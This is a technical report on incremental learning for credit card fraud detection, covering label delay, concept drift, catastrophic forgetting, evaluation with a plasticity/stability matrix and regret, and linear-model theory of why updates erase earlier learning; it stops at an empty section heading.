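# Incremental learning on transaction streams: catastrophic forgetting and model stability across updates

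## Transaction streams and the ways to keep a fraud model current

A transaction stream is a series of payments or similar records that arrive in time order and are processed one by one or in batches, often a day at a time. Banks and payment processors run classifiers on these streams to detect fraud. Customers and fraudsters both change their habits, so a classifier trained only once becomes less accurate, and its operator must either replace it from time to time or keep training it on new data. The second approach, called incremental learning, takes little computation, but a neural network trained only on recent data can lose much of what it learned from earlier data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. How much it harms a fraud model depends a good deal on how payments are labelled.

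### From payment to label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the checks an online purchase goes through, based on the system that the payments company Worldline runs. Within a few milliseconds, the terminal layer checks the card's status, balance and spending limit. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements, then deny requests that look plainly fraudulent. If the payment passes both layers, it goes through, and the system adds features that summarise the card's recent history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the locations of the latest ones. A second set of hand-written rules and a classifier then each score the payment, with the classifier estimating the probability of fraud. Only the classifier learns from data, so the problem of forgetting arises there.

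High scores raise alerts, but investigators can follow up only a few. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues agreed with Worldline on 100 cards a day for their experiments. An investigator phones the cardholder, labels the payment as fraudulent or genuine, blocks the card if necessary, and usually checks the card's other recent payments. The labels from these checks come back quickly.

All other payments start without a label. Some cardholders dispute a charge they did not make, perhaps weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the system records it as genuine by default, so any fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed enters the training data with the wrong label.

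The classifier learns from two sets of labels. Investigators supply the first set quickly, but it is small and skewed because they use the model's scores to choose which cards to check. The second set covers nearly all payments and shows the true mix of fraudulent and legitimate ones, but it arrives late and reflects conditions from a week or a month ago.

### Volume, rarity, delay and drift

Four features of the transaction stream matter for the rest of this report, and the most obvious is volume. In *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024) say a working system handles millions of transactions a day, and their extract from Worldline's stream holds about 50 million over 153 days. The volume is also growing, which Paldino, Lebichot and colleagues (2024) attribute to online shopping and the pandemic.

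Fraud is rare. It made up 0.19% of payments in Worldline's 2013 data, 0.24% in 2014–15 and 0.201% in the later extract. Even a very large daily chunk may contain only a few hundred fraudulent payments.

The third feature is label delay, which Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, define as the lag between the arrival of a record's features and the arrival of its true label. Experiments usually fix it at a round number. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*, for instance, leaves a week between the last training payment and the first test payment. Delay does most harm just after the data change. *DT-GOL* (2026), a paper on online learning with late labels, calls this interval "blind adaptation" because the new pattern has arrived but the incoming labels still belong to the old one. Delay also makes alerts less accurate in ordinary weeks. Dal Pozzolo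 and colleagues compared two classifiers. The first was trained on last week's payments with every label supplied at once, which no real system could have, and the second on data that ran a week late. In the 2014–15 data, frauds made up 63% of the first classifier's top alerts on average and 57% of the second's.

Concept drift, the fourth, is a change over time in the relation between a record's features and its label. For example, a kind of purchase that used to be harmless becomes a sign of fraud, or the reverse. In *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020) distinguish concept drift from covariate shift and prior shift. In covariate shift, the mix of payments changes but the relation stays the same, as when shoppers change their habits with the seasons and fraudsters don't. In prior shift, the share of fraud changes. Many authors, including Awad and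 Sengar, call any of these changes concept drift and use "real" drift for the narrow sense.

Drift can make a model's predictions worse even when the true boundary between the classes has not moved. As Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, the stream may move into a region that the training data covered only thinly. The model then has to rely on its rough guess about that region, which may be poor. This is a reason for caution about Awad and Sengar's suggestion that kinds of drift other than real drift may need no handling.

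Drifts also differ in pace:

- An abrupt drift replaces one pattern with another at once. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.
- In a gradual drift the old and new patterns overlap for a while, and the new one slowly takes over. Some authors set apart incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages; Khan and Sadaoui's example is fraudsters who move step by step from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots.
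- A recurring drift brings back a pattern that had gone away, such as holiday shopping.

The last kind matters most for forgetting, because old knowledge becomes useful again when a pattern recurs. After a permanent change, that knowledge is at best unused.

An operator can respond to drift actively, by updating the model when a statistical test detects a change, or passively, by updating it on a schedule. In *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021) argue for the passive approach with card payments. They reason that active detection suits a small number of major changes, while in fraud several drifts occur every day.

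### Static, retrained and incremental models

The simplest policy is to train a model once and never change it. Researchers use this static model, called Batch in the Worldline papers, mainly to measure how quickly a model becomes outdated.

Retraining builds a new model from scratch on stored data, normally a sliding window of recent days. In the Worldline experiments, the window covers about two months and moves forward one day at a time. An incremental update keeps the existing model and trains it further on newly labelled data only. The text of the 2021 paper describes the incremental model as using the two latest months, but the pseudocode uses only data that has arrived since the last update, and the running times are consistent with the pseudocode.

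On Worldline's data, Lebichot and colleagues measured about 95 seconds for a daily retraining and half a second for a daily incremental update. The ratio looks smaller in the 2024 study, where retraining took 182 minutes for the whole stream and incremental updating took 19. This is probably because the totals include work common to both policies, such as preparing the data, since about eighty half-second updates would take less than a minute.

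Storage may matter more than time. A static model needs no data once training ends, while a retrained model needs its whole window, and Lebichot and colleagues put one month at tens of gigabytes of memory. They add that data protection law, particularly the European GDPR, limits how long a company may keep transaction records. An incremental model needs only the latest labelled chunk and the payments still waiting for labels, which any updating policy has to store.

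According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), retraining from scratch is common in industry, well beyond fraud detection, even though it is expensive. Companies do it because updating a model on new data alone risks catastrophic forgetting.

### Forgetting, and when it matters

Training a network on new data moves its parameters towards values that suit the new data, and probably away from those that suited the old. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on a separate one, and found that even a little of the second training wiped out much of what the networks had learned from the first. Hinton and colleagues had conjectured in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier learning. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic"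 because people forget far less under similar conditions. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both sets if the examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity is not the cause.

Stability is a model's ability to keep its performance on earlier data through later updates, and plasticity is its ability to learn new patterns quickly. Improving one tends to weaken the other, a tradeoff known since Grossberg's work of 1982 as the stability-plasticity dilemma. A static model is perfectly stable but cannot adapt, while an incremental model with no safeguards adapts readily but may retain little. Retraining on a sliding window also causes forgetting, because a fraud pattern that last appeared three months ago has no examples in a two-month window. With a sliding window, the operator chooses when old examples drop out, whereas nobody knows in advance how fast an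 incremental model will lose a pattern.

Forgetting matters if old patterns come back. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025), a review, warns that launderers could return to an older method once detection systems no longer recognise it. Lebichot and colleagues make a similar point about rare but decisive events, such as holidays or leaks on social media, which may be absent from the training data for months. A fraud model can relearn a pattern that returns, but only slowly, because quick labels come only from cards that the model has flagged. If it has forgotten the pattern, it will give those frauds low scores, investigators will not call about them, and the labels will arrive later, through cardholders' disputes. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, not a measured result, but it suggests that forgetting does more harm in fraud detection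 than in a stream where every label arrives on time.

However, Cossu and colleagues note that when a new concept contradicts an old one, a model should not try to preserve both. If a merchant that used to attract fraud has since secured its site, a model that still rates its customers as riskier wastes alerts. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) lists forgetting outdated information among the ways to keep a system current. But when a pattern disappears, nobody can tell at first whether it has gone for good. According to the 2024 study, Worldline prefers to put the accuracy of the top alerts first and to use low forgetting to choose between models that are about equally accurate.

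### What the scores measure

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. Suppose 400 of a day's 200,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 400 payments, 200 of which are fraudulent. Its precision and recall are both 50%.

Suppose the number of frauds now falls to 200, while the model and the characteristics of both fraudulent and genuine payments stay the same. The model catches 100 frauds and still flags about 200 honest customers, so recall is still 50% but precision has dropped to 33%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, treat this as a general monitoring problem. Precision changes with the fraud rate even when the model has not become better or worse, while recall and specificity (the share of genuine payments that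 the model does not flag) do not.

Fraud teams nevertheless care most about a form of precision because their time is limited, as the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* explains. Pr@100 is the share of true frauds among the day's 100 riskiest transactions or cards. Counting by card is closer to an investigator's work, since one phone call settles several payments. Pr@100 also depends strongly on how much fraud there is. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tracked three classifiers on Worldline's data through 2014–15, one of which they never updated. The card-level precision of all three peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, so even the model that was never updated appeared to improve.

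AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, scores the whole ranking by averaging precision over every level of recall, from the few most suspicious payments down to the point where the model has caught every fraud. It too depends on the fraud rate. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of fraud, so the scores of around 10% in the Worldline studies are some fifty times better than chance.

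These properties matter because a stream can grow in volume or in difficulty, and the two affect the scores differently. If payments double and nothing else changes, the top 100 come from a pool with twice as many frauds, so Pr@100 will tend to rise, even though investigators reach a smaller share of all frauds. Difficulty can increase because frauds become rarer, split into new subtypes or look more like honest payments. Rarity alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Awad and Sengar observe that a moderately imbalanced stream with overlapping classes can be harder to learn than a severely imbalanced one with well-separated classes.

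The number of updates can also grow independently of the other two. On the same payments, a model has 365 chances a year to overwrite something it has learned if it is updated daily, and 12 if it is updated monthly. The 2021 Worldline study compared updates every day, every seven days and every thirty days on one stream, although the longer intervals also meant larger chunks and staler models.

A drop in precision may only mean that there was less fraud that month. A drop in recall is more serious, but today's frauds may be harder to spot than last month's for any model, even one that has forgotten nothing. To tell forgetting from harder fraud, an evaluator can rescore an earlier day's payments with the updated model, since those payments have not changed.

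## How forgetting and stability are measured when labels arrive late

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes prequential evaluation, or test-then-train, as the most common way to evaluate a classifier on a stream. The model predicts each record before learning from it, and the evaluator keeps a running score of the predictions but does not rescore an earlier day's payments. To follow recent performance, the evaluator either counts only the latest records, in a sliding window, or multiplies older results by a fading factor slightly below one at every step.

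### Scoring new payments under label delay

The model may change several times before a payment's label arrives, so the evaluator has to decide which prediction to score. Awad and Sengar queue the prediction made when the payment arrives and score it when the label comes. That suits fraud detection, where the alert depends on the score at the time of payment. Lebichot and colleagues follow the same rule in their 2024 study. Each day they train the model on the chunk from seven days earlier, rank the current day's payments by risk, and compute Pr@100 and AUPRC for that day. The model has not learned any labels from the week in between.

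They worked on past data, so they could look up every label for scoring. An operator who wants an up-to-date score has only some of the labels, and Prati and de Faria describe when a score from those labels is misleading. If neither the delay nor the choice of labelled records depends on the model or the true class, the score is out of date but not otherwise misleading. Fraud labels fail both conditions, because investigators choose cards by the model's scores, and a fraud may get its label before the system declares the honest payments around it genuine. Prati and de Faria fill in each missing label with the model's own probability, calibrated against the labels that have already arrived, and replace it when the true label arrives. In their tests, this recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision. It cannot help when the delay is as long as the evaluation window,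 because the window then contains only the model's own estimates.

A prequential score covers only new data, even when every label is available. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading this can be on two large streams of photographs. In one stream, the task was to identify which of 10,788 landmarks each photograph showed. A classifier that ignored the picture and repeated the previous label was right half the time, because neighbouring photographs often showed the same place. A network built to follow the newest examples closely reached 82% accuracy on incoming photographs, but at the end of the stream it got only 5% right on test photographs from the whole period. On the other stream, the figures were 27% and 1%. In *TiC-LM* (2025), which trained language models on 114 successive months of web text, the training schedule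 that did best on the current month also forgot the most.

A fraud model whose labels arrive a week late cannot copy the previous label, so its prequential score is less open to inflation from copying. Hammoud and colleagues recommend a similar delay, testing on records far enough ahead that their labels no longer resemble the latest ones. But a fraud model that has forgotten a holiday pattern can still score well every day until the next holiday.

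### The score matrix

To see what a model has lost, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested every version of it on every part of the data. They used a sequence of T tasks, such as groups of image classes, each with its own test set. After training on task i, they tested the model on all T tasks and entered its accuracy on task j in a table as R(i, j). They computed three measures from this table:

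- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, R(T, 1) to R(T, T), which holds the final model's scores on all tasks.
- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over all tasks except the last. It measures how each task's score has changed since the model learned that task, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting.
- Forward transfer is the mean of R(i−1, i) − b(i) over all tasks except the first, where b(i) is the accuracy of an untrained model. It measures how far earlier training helps with a task the model has not yet learned.

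Average accuracy can hide whether a model has forgotten an old task or failed to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model that forgets the first task completely, scoring 0% on it and 100% on the second, has the same average as a model that learns nothing new and gets the opposite scores.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting on a task as the best earlier score minus the current one. In the paper's example, accuracy on the first task starts at 0.7 and moves to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the model learns three more tasks. Backward transfer for the first task is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7, but forgetting is 0.3, because it is measured from the 0.8 reached after the second task.

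A six-point drop in accuracy matters more for a model that scored 30% than for one that scored 90%. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) therefore defines a forgetting rate as the average relative drop in accuracy, and *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) uses a similar ratio measured from the best earlier score.

### The plasticity/stability matrix

These measures assume separate tasks and immediate labels, and a payment stream has neither. Lebichot and colleagues designed a plasticity/stability matrix for fraud detection that allows for the label delay. Each entry M(i, j) is the day-j model's score on day i's payments, so rows are test days and columns are model versions, the reverse of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's layout. With a label delay of g days, here seven, the day-j model has learned only from the labels of payments made up to day j − g.

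The matrix has three regions:

- Below the main diagonal, the model is older than the payments. These entries show how well it copes with later drift. Lebichot and colleagues leave them out of their assessment because high accuracy far ahead is not a realistic demand.
- Between the main diagonal and the seventh diagonal above it, the model is up to a week newer than the payments but has not yet learned their labels. This region measures plasticity. The main diagonal itself holds the daily prequential scores.
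- Above the seventh diagonal, the model has learned the day's labels and has since trained on later days. Lebichot and colleagues call this region the catastrophic triangle and use it to measure forgetting.

The seventh diagonal holds the scores M(i, i+g) of models that have just learned the labels of the day in question. Regret is the relative fall from that score:

R(i, j) = [M(i, i+g) − M(i, j)] / M(i, i+g)

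If a model's Pr@100 on one day's payments is 0.30 just after it trains on them, and a later version scores 0.24 on the same payments, the regret is (0.30 − 0.24)/0.30 = 0.20. A negative regret means later training improved the score.

The following small, invented example uses weekly chunks, so a seven-day gap is one column. Each entry is a Pr@100 value.

| Payments from | Model of week 1 | Model of week 2 | Model of week 3 | Model of week 4 |
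|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Week 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Week 3 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Week 4 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The prequential scores on the main diagonal are 0.22, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25, so the model seems to be improving on new payments. The reference scores, one step to the right, are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32. Three entries remain in the catastrophic triangle. The regret for week 1 is 0.10 in the third version and 0.20 in the fourth, and the regret for week 2 is (0.28 − 0.21)/0.28 = 0.25 in the fourth. The mean regret is about 0.18, so the model has lost nearly a fifth of its precision on old weeks while its prequential scores rose.

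The gap also affects the older measures. Backward transfer should compare the final version's scores on weeks 1 and 2 with the reference scores, which gives differences of −0.06 and −0.07 and a mean of −0.065. An evaluator who ignored the delay would instead subtract the main diagonal for weeks 1 to 3 and get +0.02, 0 and +0.08. The mean would be about +0.03, so a model that forgets would appear to improve on old data.

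Regret can also mislead because M(i, i+g) measures how well a model ranks payments it has just trained on, whereas image benchmarks normally test on examples kept out of training. Part of that high score may reflect memory of individual payments, and the later decline may be the loss of this memory rather than of a fraud pattern that could return. Lebichot and colleagues found that one method reached the highest peaks just after the gap and then fell steeply, which gave it large regrets. Holding back some of each day's cards from training would separate the two kinds of loss, but with only a few hundred frauds a day, a tenth of the cards would contain only a few dozen frauds to test on.

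The ratio is also unstable when the reference score is low. If a model finds 5 frauds in a day's top 100 and a later version finds 4, the regret is 0.20, the same as for a fall from 30 to 24. A static model has zero regret because all its versions are identical, so regret means little without the scores on new payments. Regret also doesn't measure prediction churn, the share of cases on which two versions give different decisions. If two versions each find 30 frauds, the regret is zero even if they find different ones.

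### When harder data look like forgetting

A model's score can fall because the problem has become harder, even if the model has forgotten nothing. In *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) give the extreme case of a classifier that guesses at random while the number of classes grows from two to ten in five steps. Its accuracy on the first two classes falls from 50% to 10%, so the usual formula gives 40 points of forgetting on the first task and an average of 16 over the four earlier tasks. They correct for this by dividing a model's scores by those of the random classifier. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) also notes that average forgetting mixes real forgetting with greater difficulty when classes accumulate.

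Fraud detection keeps the same two classes throughout, but a new kind of fraud could have a similar effect. Once the model learns to flag it, legitimate payments that resemble it also get higher scores, including payments from old days. Some of those may push old frauds out of the top 100. Pr@100 on the old days then falls, even though the model gives the old frauds the same scores as before.

On new days, precision also falls when fraud becomes rarer, and a formula gives the size of the effect. If π is the share of fraud, r the recall and f the false positive rate (the share of genuine payments that the model flags), then

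precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

A model with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate loses precision when fraud becomes rarer. On a day with 100,000 payments and a 1% fraud rate, it catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and flags 990 honest payments, so its precision is 800/1,790, or about 45%. If the fraud rate is 0.2%, it catches 160 of 200 frauds and flags 998 honest payments, so its precision falls to 160/1,158, or about 14%.

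Prati and de Faria use this relation to split a change in precision into a part due to the fraud rate and a part due to recall and false positives. The split is only approximate when the fraud rate changes a lot, but summing it over small intermediate steps makes it more accurate. To detect a change, they monitor recall and specificity directly.

Even recall can be misleading if the evaluator averages it over time, because periods with many frauds dominate the average. In one of Prati and de Faria's examples, recall drops from 75% to 50% just as the positive class becomes a quarter as common, and two steps later the running estimate is still 62.5%. Prati and de Faria avoid this by fading old results each time a new member of the class arrives, regardless of the time between arrivals. The estimate then covers a fixed number of recent frauds, though in a quiet period they may go back weeks.

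Growing transaction volume can raise Pr@100 even as the daily check catches a smaller share of fraud. Suppose a day has 100,000 payments with 200 frauds, and the model places 40 frauds in its top 100, 25 of them in the top 50. Pr@100 is 40%, and investigators who check the top 100 reach 20% of all frauds. If volume doubles with the same mix of payments, the new top 100 is equivalent to two copies of the old top 50, so it holds 50 frauds. Pr@100 rises to 50%, but investigators now reach only 50 of 400 frauds, or 12.5%. An operator who watched only precision would see an improvement, although the share of frauds missed by the daily check had risen from 80% to 87.5%.

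### Comparisons that separate the causes

Each row of the matrix shows how successive versions of the model score on the same payments. The fraud rate, volume and mix of frauds stay the same, so a fall in score along the row must come from the updates, provided the labels are also fixed. If some versions are scored against the labels known in March and others against those known in June, disputes that arrived in between will change the scores. A fall is not always harmful, since the older payments may contain patterns that newer data contradict.

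Each column contains one model's scores on different sets of payments. A static model's daily scores form one long column. If they fall, the payments have become less like those the model was trained on, have become harder to classify, or contain less fraud. The column alone is not enough to tell these causes apart, because a model trained on recent data might have scored well on the same payments.

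That requires a second model, freshly trained and tested on the same day. Chaudhry and colleagues use one to measure the inability to learn something new, which they call intransigence. They train a reference model on all the data so far and subtract the incremental model's score on the newest task from the reference model's score. *TiC-LM* applies the idea to a whole matrix. It takes every version's score on a given month and subtracts the score of a model trained from scratch on all months, in order to "control for inherent difficulty differences". *TiC-LM* and Lebichot and colleagues both call their measure regret, but *TiC-LM* compares the model with another model, while Lebichot and colleagues measure the fall from the same model's earlier score.

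Subtracting the reference score shows the tradeoff in *TiC-LM* between performance on current and earlier months. The scores are log-perplexities, which measure prediction error on text, so lower is better. With the larger training budget, the schedule that did best on current months was 0.011 better than the reference on those months but 0.082 worse on earlier ones. When half of each month's training text came from older months, the model was 0.007 worse than the reference on both.

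Suppose an incremental fraud-detection model's Pr@100 on new payments falls from 0.30 in March to 0.24 in April. If a fresh model's Pr@100 falls from 0.31 to 0.25 over the same period, the gap stays at 0.01 and the drop comes from the data. If the fresh model still scores 0.31 in April, the gap has grown to 0.07 and the problem lies in the incremental model. It may have forgotten something useful or failed to learn something new, and the rows for earlier days help to show which.

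The measured gap between the incremental model and the reference depends on the reference's training data. A reference retrained on the last two months has no examples of older fraud patterns. If one returns, both models may miss it, and the gap will be small. A reference trained on the full history avoids this problem, but data retention limits may rule it out. Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximate reference when the ideal one is impractical to train.

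### Ranking methods over many days

Daily fraud-detection scores vary widely, so a difference between two methods' averages may be due to chance. Lebichot and colleagues check for this with the Friedman-Nemenyi test. They rank the methods from best to worst each day and average each method's ranks over all days. The Friedman test checks whether these averages differ by more than chance would produce if all methods were equally good. If they do, two methods differ significantly when the gap between their average ranks exceeds the Nemenyi test's critical difference. Ranking keeps a few days with exceptional fraud from dominating the result, but it discards the size of each difference, so catching one more fraud than another method counts as much as catching twenty more.

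The test also treats each day as independent evidence. Neighbouring days share cards, fraud campaigns and nearly the same model, so a method that is ahead on Monday will probably be ahead on Tuesday for the same reason. On Elec2, a stream of electricity-market records, Prati and de Faria found that the variance of a running error estimate was nine times what independent records would give, although some of that may reflect real drift. On a stream of airline records, the factor was only 1.04. If daily fraud scores behaved like Elec2, 70 days would give about as much information as eight independent ones.

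The problem is greater for regret. Lebichot and colleagues ran the test once on 70 daily scores, each averaged over five training runs, and once on all the regrets in the catastrophic triangle. With 70 days and a seven-day gap, that triangle has 1,953 entries. The critical difference shrinks with the square root of the number of entries, so it is about five times smaller than for the daily scores, even though the data cover the same 70 days. All regrets in a row share one reference score, and neighbouring columns come from models that differ by a single update. Small differences in regret can therefore look significant on weak evidence. Averaging the regrets for each test day before ranking would at least count each day once. Averaging over blocks of several weeks would also reduce the correlation between neighbouring values, but 70 days contain very few such blocks.

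## Theory: why an update can erase earlier learning, and when it helps

A score matrix can show that updates have lowered a model's scores on old payments, but not why. The scores fall because the model uses the same weights for every pattern it has learned, so changing them for one pattern also changes its output for others. A model with two weights is enough to demonstrate this.

### Interference in a two-weight model

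Suppose a model scores a payment with a weighted sum of two features. The first feature is 1 if the payment comes from a new device, and the second is 1 if the customer has passed an extra identity check. In pattern A, a payment comes from a new device without the check, so x = (1, 0), and it is fraudulent, so y = 1. The weights (1, 0) fit this pattern exactly.

The next chunk contains only pattern B, in which the customer uses a new device, passes the check and is genuine: x = (1, 1), y = 0. The model's output is 1, so its error (target minus output) is −1. The smallest change in the weights that removes this error is

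new weights = old weights + error × x / |x|² = (1, 0) − (1, 1)/2 = (0.5, −0.5)

The output for B is now correctly 0, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would have fitted both patterns, but the new chunk had no example of A, so (0.5, −0.5) fitted it equally well.

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which moves the weights in many small steps against the gradient of the loss. The dot product of the gradients for A and B determines whether a step for B also helps A. If it is positive, a small step for B lowers the loss on A too, and if it is negative, the step raises it. In a linear model with squared error, the dot product is proportional to the product of the two errors times the overlap between the two feature vectors. Halfway through the update above, at (0.75, −0.25), the error is 0.25 on A and −0.5 on B. The errors have opposite signs and the overlap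 is 1, so the gradients conflict. If B's features had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the update would not have changed the output for A.

The damage shrinks if the two patterns keep returning in turn:

| Trained on | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
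| A | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to (1, −1). *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. When a linear model has more weights than a task can determine, gradient descent run to convergence makes exactly this smallest change. For two alternating tasks, the paper's bound on the squared distance to the joint solution is multiplied by cos⁴θ each round, where θ is the smallest non-zero angle between the tasks' feature directions. Here θ is 45°, so the factor is a quarter for the squared distance and a half for the distance.

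The same angle determines how much a single pass erases. Forgetting is zero if the feature directions coincide or are perpendicular, and greatest at 45°, as in the example. If tasks never repeat, Evron and colleagues can construct sequences in which the model forgets almost everything. If tasks recur in a cycle or in random order, forgetting tends to zero. Evron and colleagues mention weekly, monthly and annual cycles in online shopping as a natural case.

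However, their proof assumes that one set of weights fits every task. If payments from new devices without the check became genuine, no weights could fit both the old pattern A and the new one, and training on them alternately would keep changing the output back and forth indefinitely.

### What linear theory says about similarity, order and size

Evron and colleagues therefore describe covariate shift. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, study the opposite case, in which the inputs keep the same distribution and only their relation to the label changes. Each task has its own true weights, w₁ for the first and w₂ for the second. The features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Every task has n examples with noise variance σ², and the model has p weights, where p > n. On each task, the model changes its weights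 by the smallest amount that fits the task's examples exactly. Its error on a task is the squared distance between its weights and the task's true weights, and forgetting is the rise in that error since the model learned the task.

Write r for 1 − n/p and D for |w₂ − w₁|², the squared distance between the two tasks. Their result for two tasks can then take this form:

expected forgetting = (1 − r)(D − r|w₁|²) + nrσ²/(p − n − 1)

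Consider the case where the model has twice as many weights as each task has training examples, the data has no noise, and each task's true weight vector has length 1. Forgetting is then 0.75 for two unrelated tasks and 1.75 if the second task reverses the first. For two identical tasks it is −0.25, which means that training on the second task improved the model on the first.

Lin and colleagues found the same tendency in a convolutional network trained to classify handwritten digits by whether they belonged to a given set, which changed between tasks. The first set was 0 to 4, and the network forgot less the more the second set overlapped with it. With no overlap, the second task reversed every label, which is a crude version of real concept drift.

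In longer sequences, similarity can have the opposite effect. With four tasks, making the first two less alike can reduce average forgetting, and the formula implies that this happens when the model has fewer than about 2.6 weights per example. The reduction results from how forgetting is measured. A model trained first on a very different task 1 is worse at task 2 from the start, so its performance on task 2 has less room to fall. Its average error over all tasks still rises. Similarly, a low reference score can make a fraud model's regret look better than it should.

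In this theory, forgetting also vanishes as the number of weights grows while n stays fixed. But the model's average error then approaches that of an untrained model, because each chunk changes so large a model so little that it learns almost nothing. The order of tasks matters too, though a bank cannot choose the order in which fraudsters change their methods. Forgetting is lowest when dissimilar tasks are adjacent early in the sequence, and strict alternation is best in some small cases with two kinds of task.

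The result most relevant to fraud detection may be the one for models with fewer weights than examples. Once trained, such a model depends only on the newest task, and forgetting equals the average squared distance between that task and the earlier ones. Worldline's stream has roughly 330,000 payments a day, far more than the number of weights in a linear model with a few dozen features. If such a model trained to convergence on each day's chunk, yesterday's weights would have no influence on today's. An incremental linear model therefore retains earlier learning only because each update stops early.

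### Bounds for a single pass over the data

In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) analyse updates that do stop early. The model trains on each chunk once, taking one gradient step per record in random order, and never revisits old data. They assume that the loss on every record is smooth and convex, so it has no poor local minima, and that all tasks have the same number of records and the same noise. Logistic regression meets the convexity condition, but neural networks do not. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the logistic regression loss strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least some amount μ in every direction.

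Forgetting is again the rise in squared distance from an old task's best weights. In the strongly convex case, with step size γ, the bound depends on q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ. If the chunks are long enough for q to be below 1, the bound for two tasks is

expected forgetting ≤ (2 + q)D + V

where V is a noise term that grows in proportion to n. A greater distance between tasks always raises the bound. More data per task lowers q but raises V, so it can work either way at first, and the noise term dominates eventually. With more than two tasks, a gap counts for less the more tasks follow it. In the general convex case, which lacks the guaranteed curvature, more data only loosens the bound, through a noise term proportional to n². That result holds only for step sizes below a limit that shrinks as n grows.

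These upper bounds are loose. If a model moves all the way from the first task's best weights to the second's, its forgetting is D, but the bound is at least 2D. Because a rising bound does not prove that forgetting rises, the experiments matter more than usual.

Cao and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on six tasks in a row, without replay, and averaged the results over five runs. In one benchmark, each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed way. The first column of scores below can be calculated from the other two.

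| Images per task | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 70.0% | 72.5% | +3.0 points |
| 2,500 | 74.8% | 68.7% | −7.3 points |
| 5,000 | 70.9% | 57.9% | −15.6 points |

With 5,000 images per task, the network learned each new task about as well as with 1,500 but was 15 points worse at the end, so it had forgotten more. In the second benchmark, where each task adds ten new classes of photographs, backward transfer worsened from −18.0 to −25.3 points. Cao and colleagues point out that more data in a single pass also means more training steps away from the earlier tasks. But they enlarged all the tasks together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of more data in later tasks.

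Forgetting also increased when tasks were less similar. When a later digit task used the same scrambling as the first, backward transfer was +0.6 points. It fell to −4.5 when 40% of the pixel positions differed and to −5.5 when all did. On photographs, backward transfer was −22.4 when the classes were identical and −26.5 when they were entirely different. Their experiments on task order support keeping similar tasks together, contrary to the advice of Lin and colleagues.

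The photograph and digit benchmarks only partly match fraud detection, which is a single binary task that drifts. In the photograph benchmark, all classes share one output layer, so training on ten new classes lowers the outputs for the old ones. Fraud detection has two fixed classes, so it avoids that source of forgetting. The digit benchmark is closer, but scrambling every pixel is a far more abrupt change than the one from one day's payments to the next. D is probably small between neighbouring days. The distance that matters is between today's payments and an old pattern that may return, such as last December's.

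The assumption of equal chunks fails when a stream grows. If volume doubles and the step size stays the same, the model takes twice as many steps a day. In the strongly convex analysis, the influence of the previous weights is multiplied by (1 − γμ)ⁿ per chunk, so a growing stream would erase old patterns faster even if its contents did not change. Halving the step size would roughly cancel the effect. These predictions follow from the formula, but none of the studies discussed here tested them on payments.

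None of the three analyses deals with rare classes. When one payment in 500 is fraudulent, the weights that minimize the average loss mostly reflect genuine payments. Two days can then look similar under D even though a small but costly type of fraud has disappeared from the second.

### Loss of plasticity

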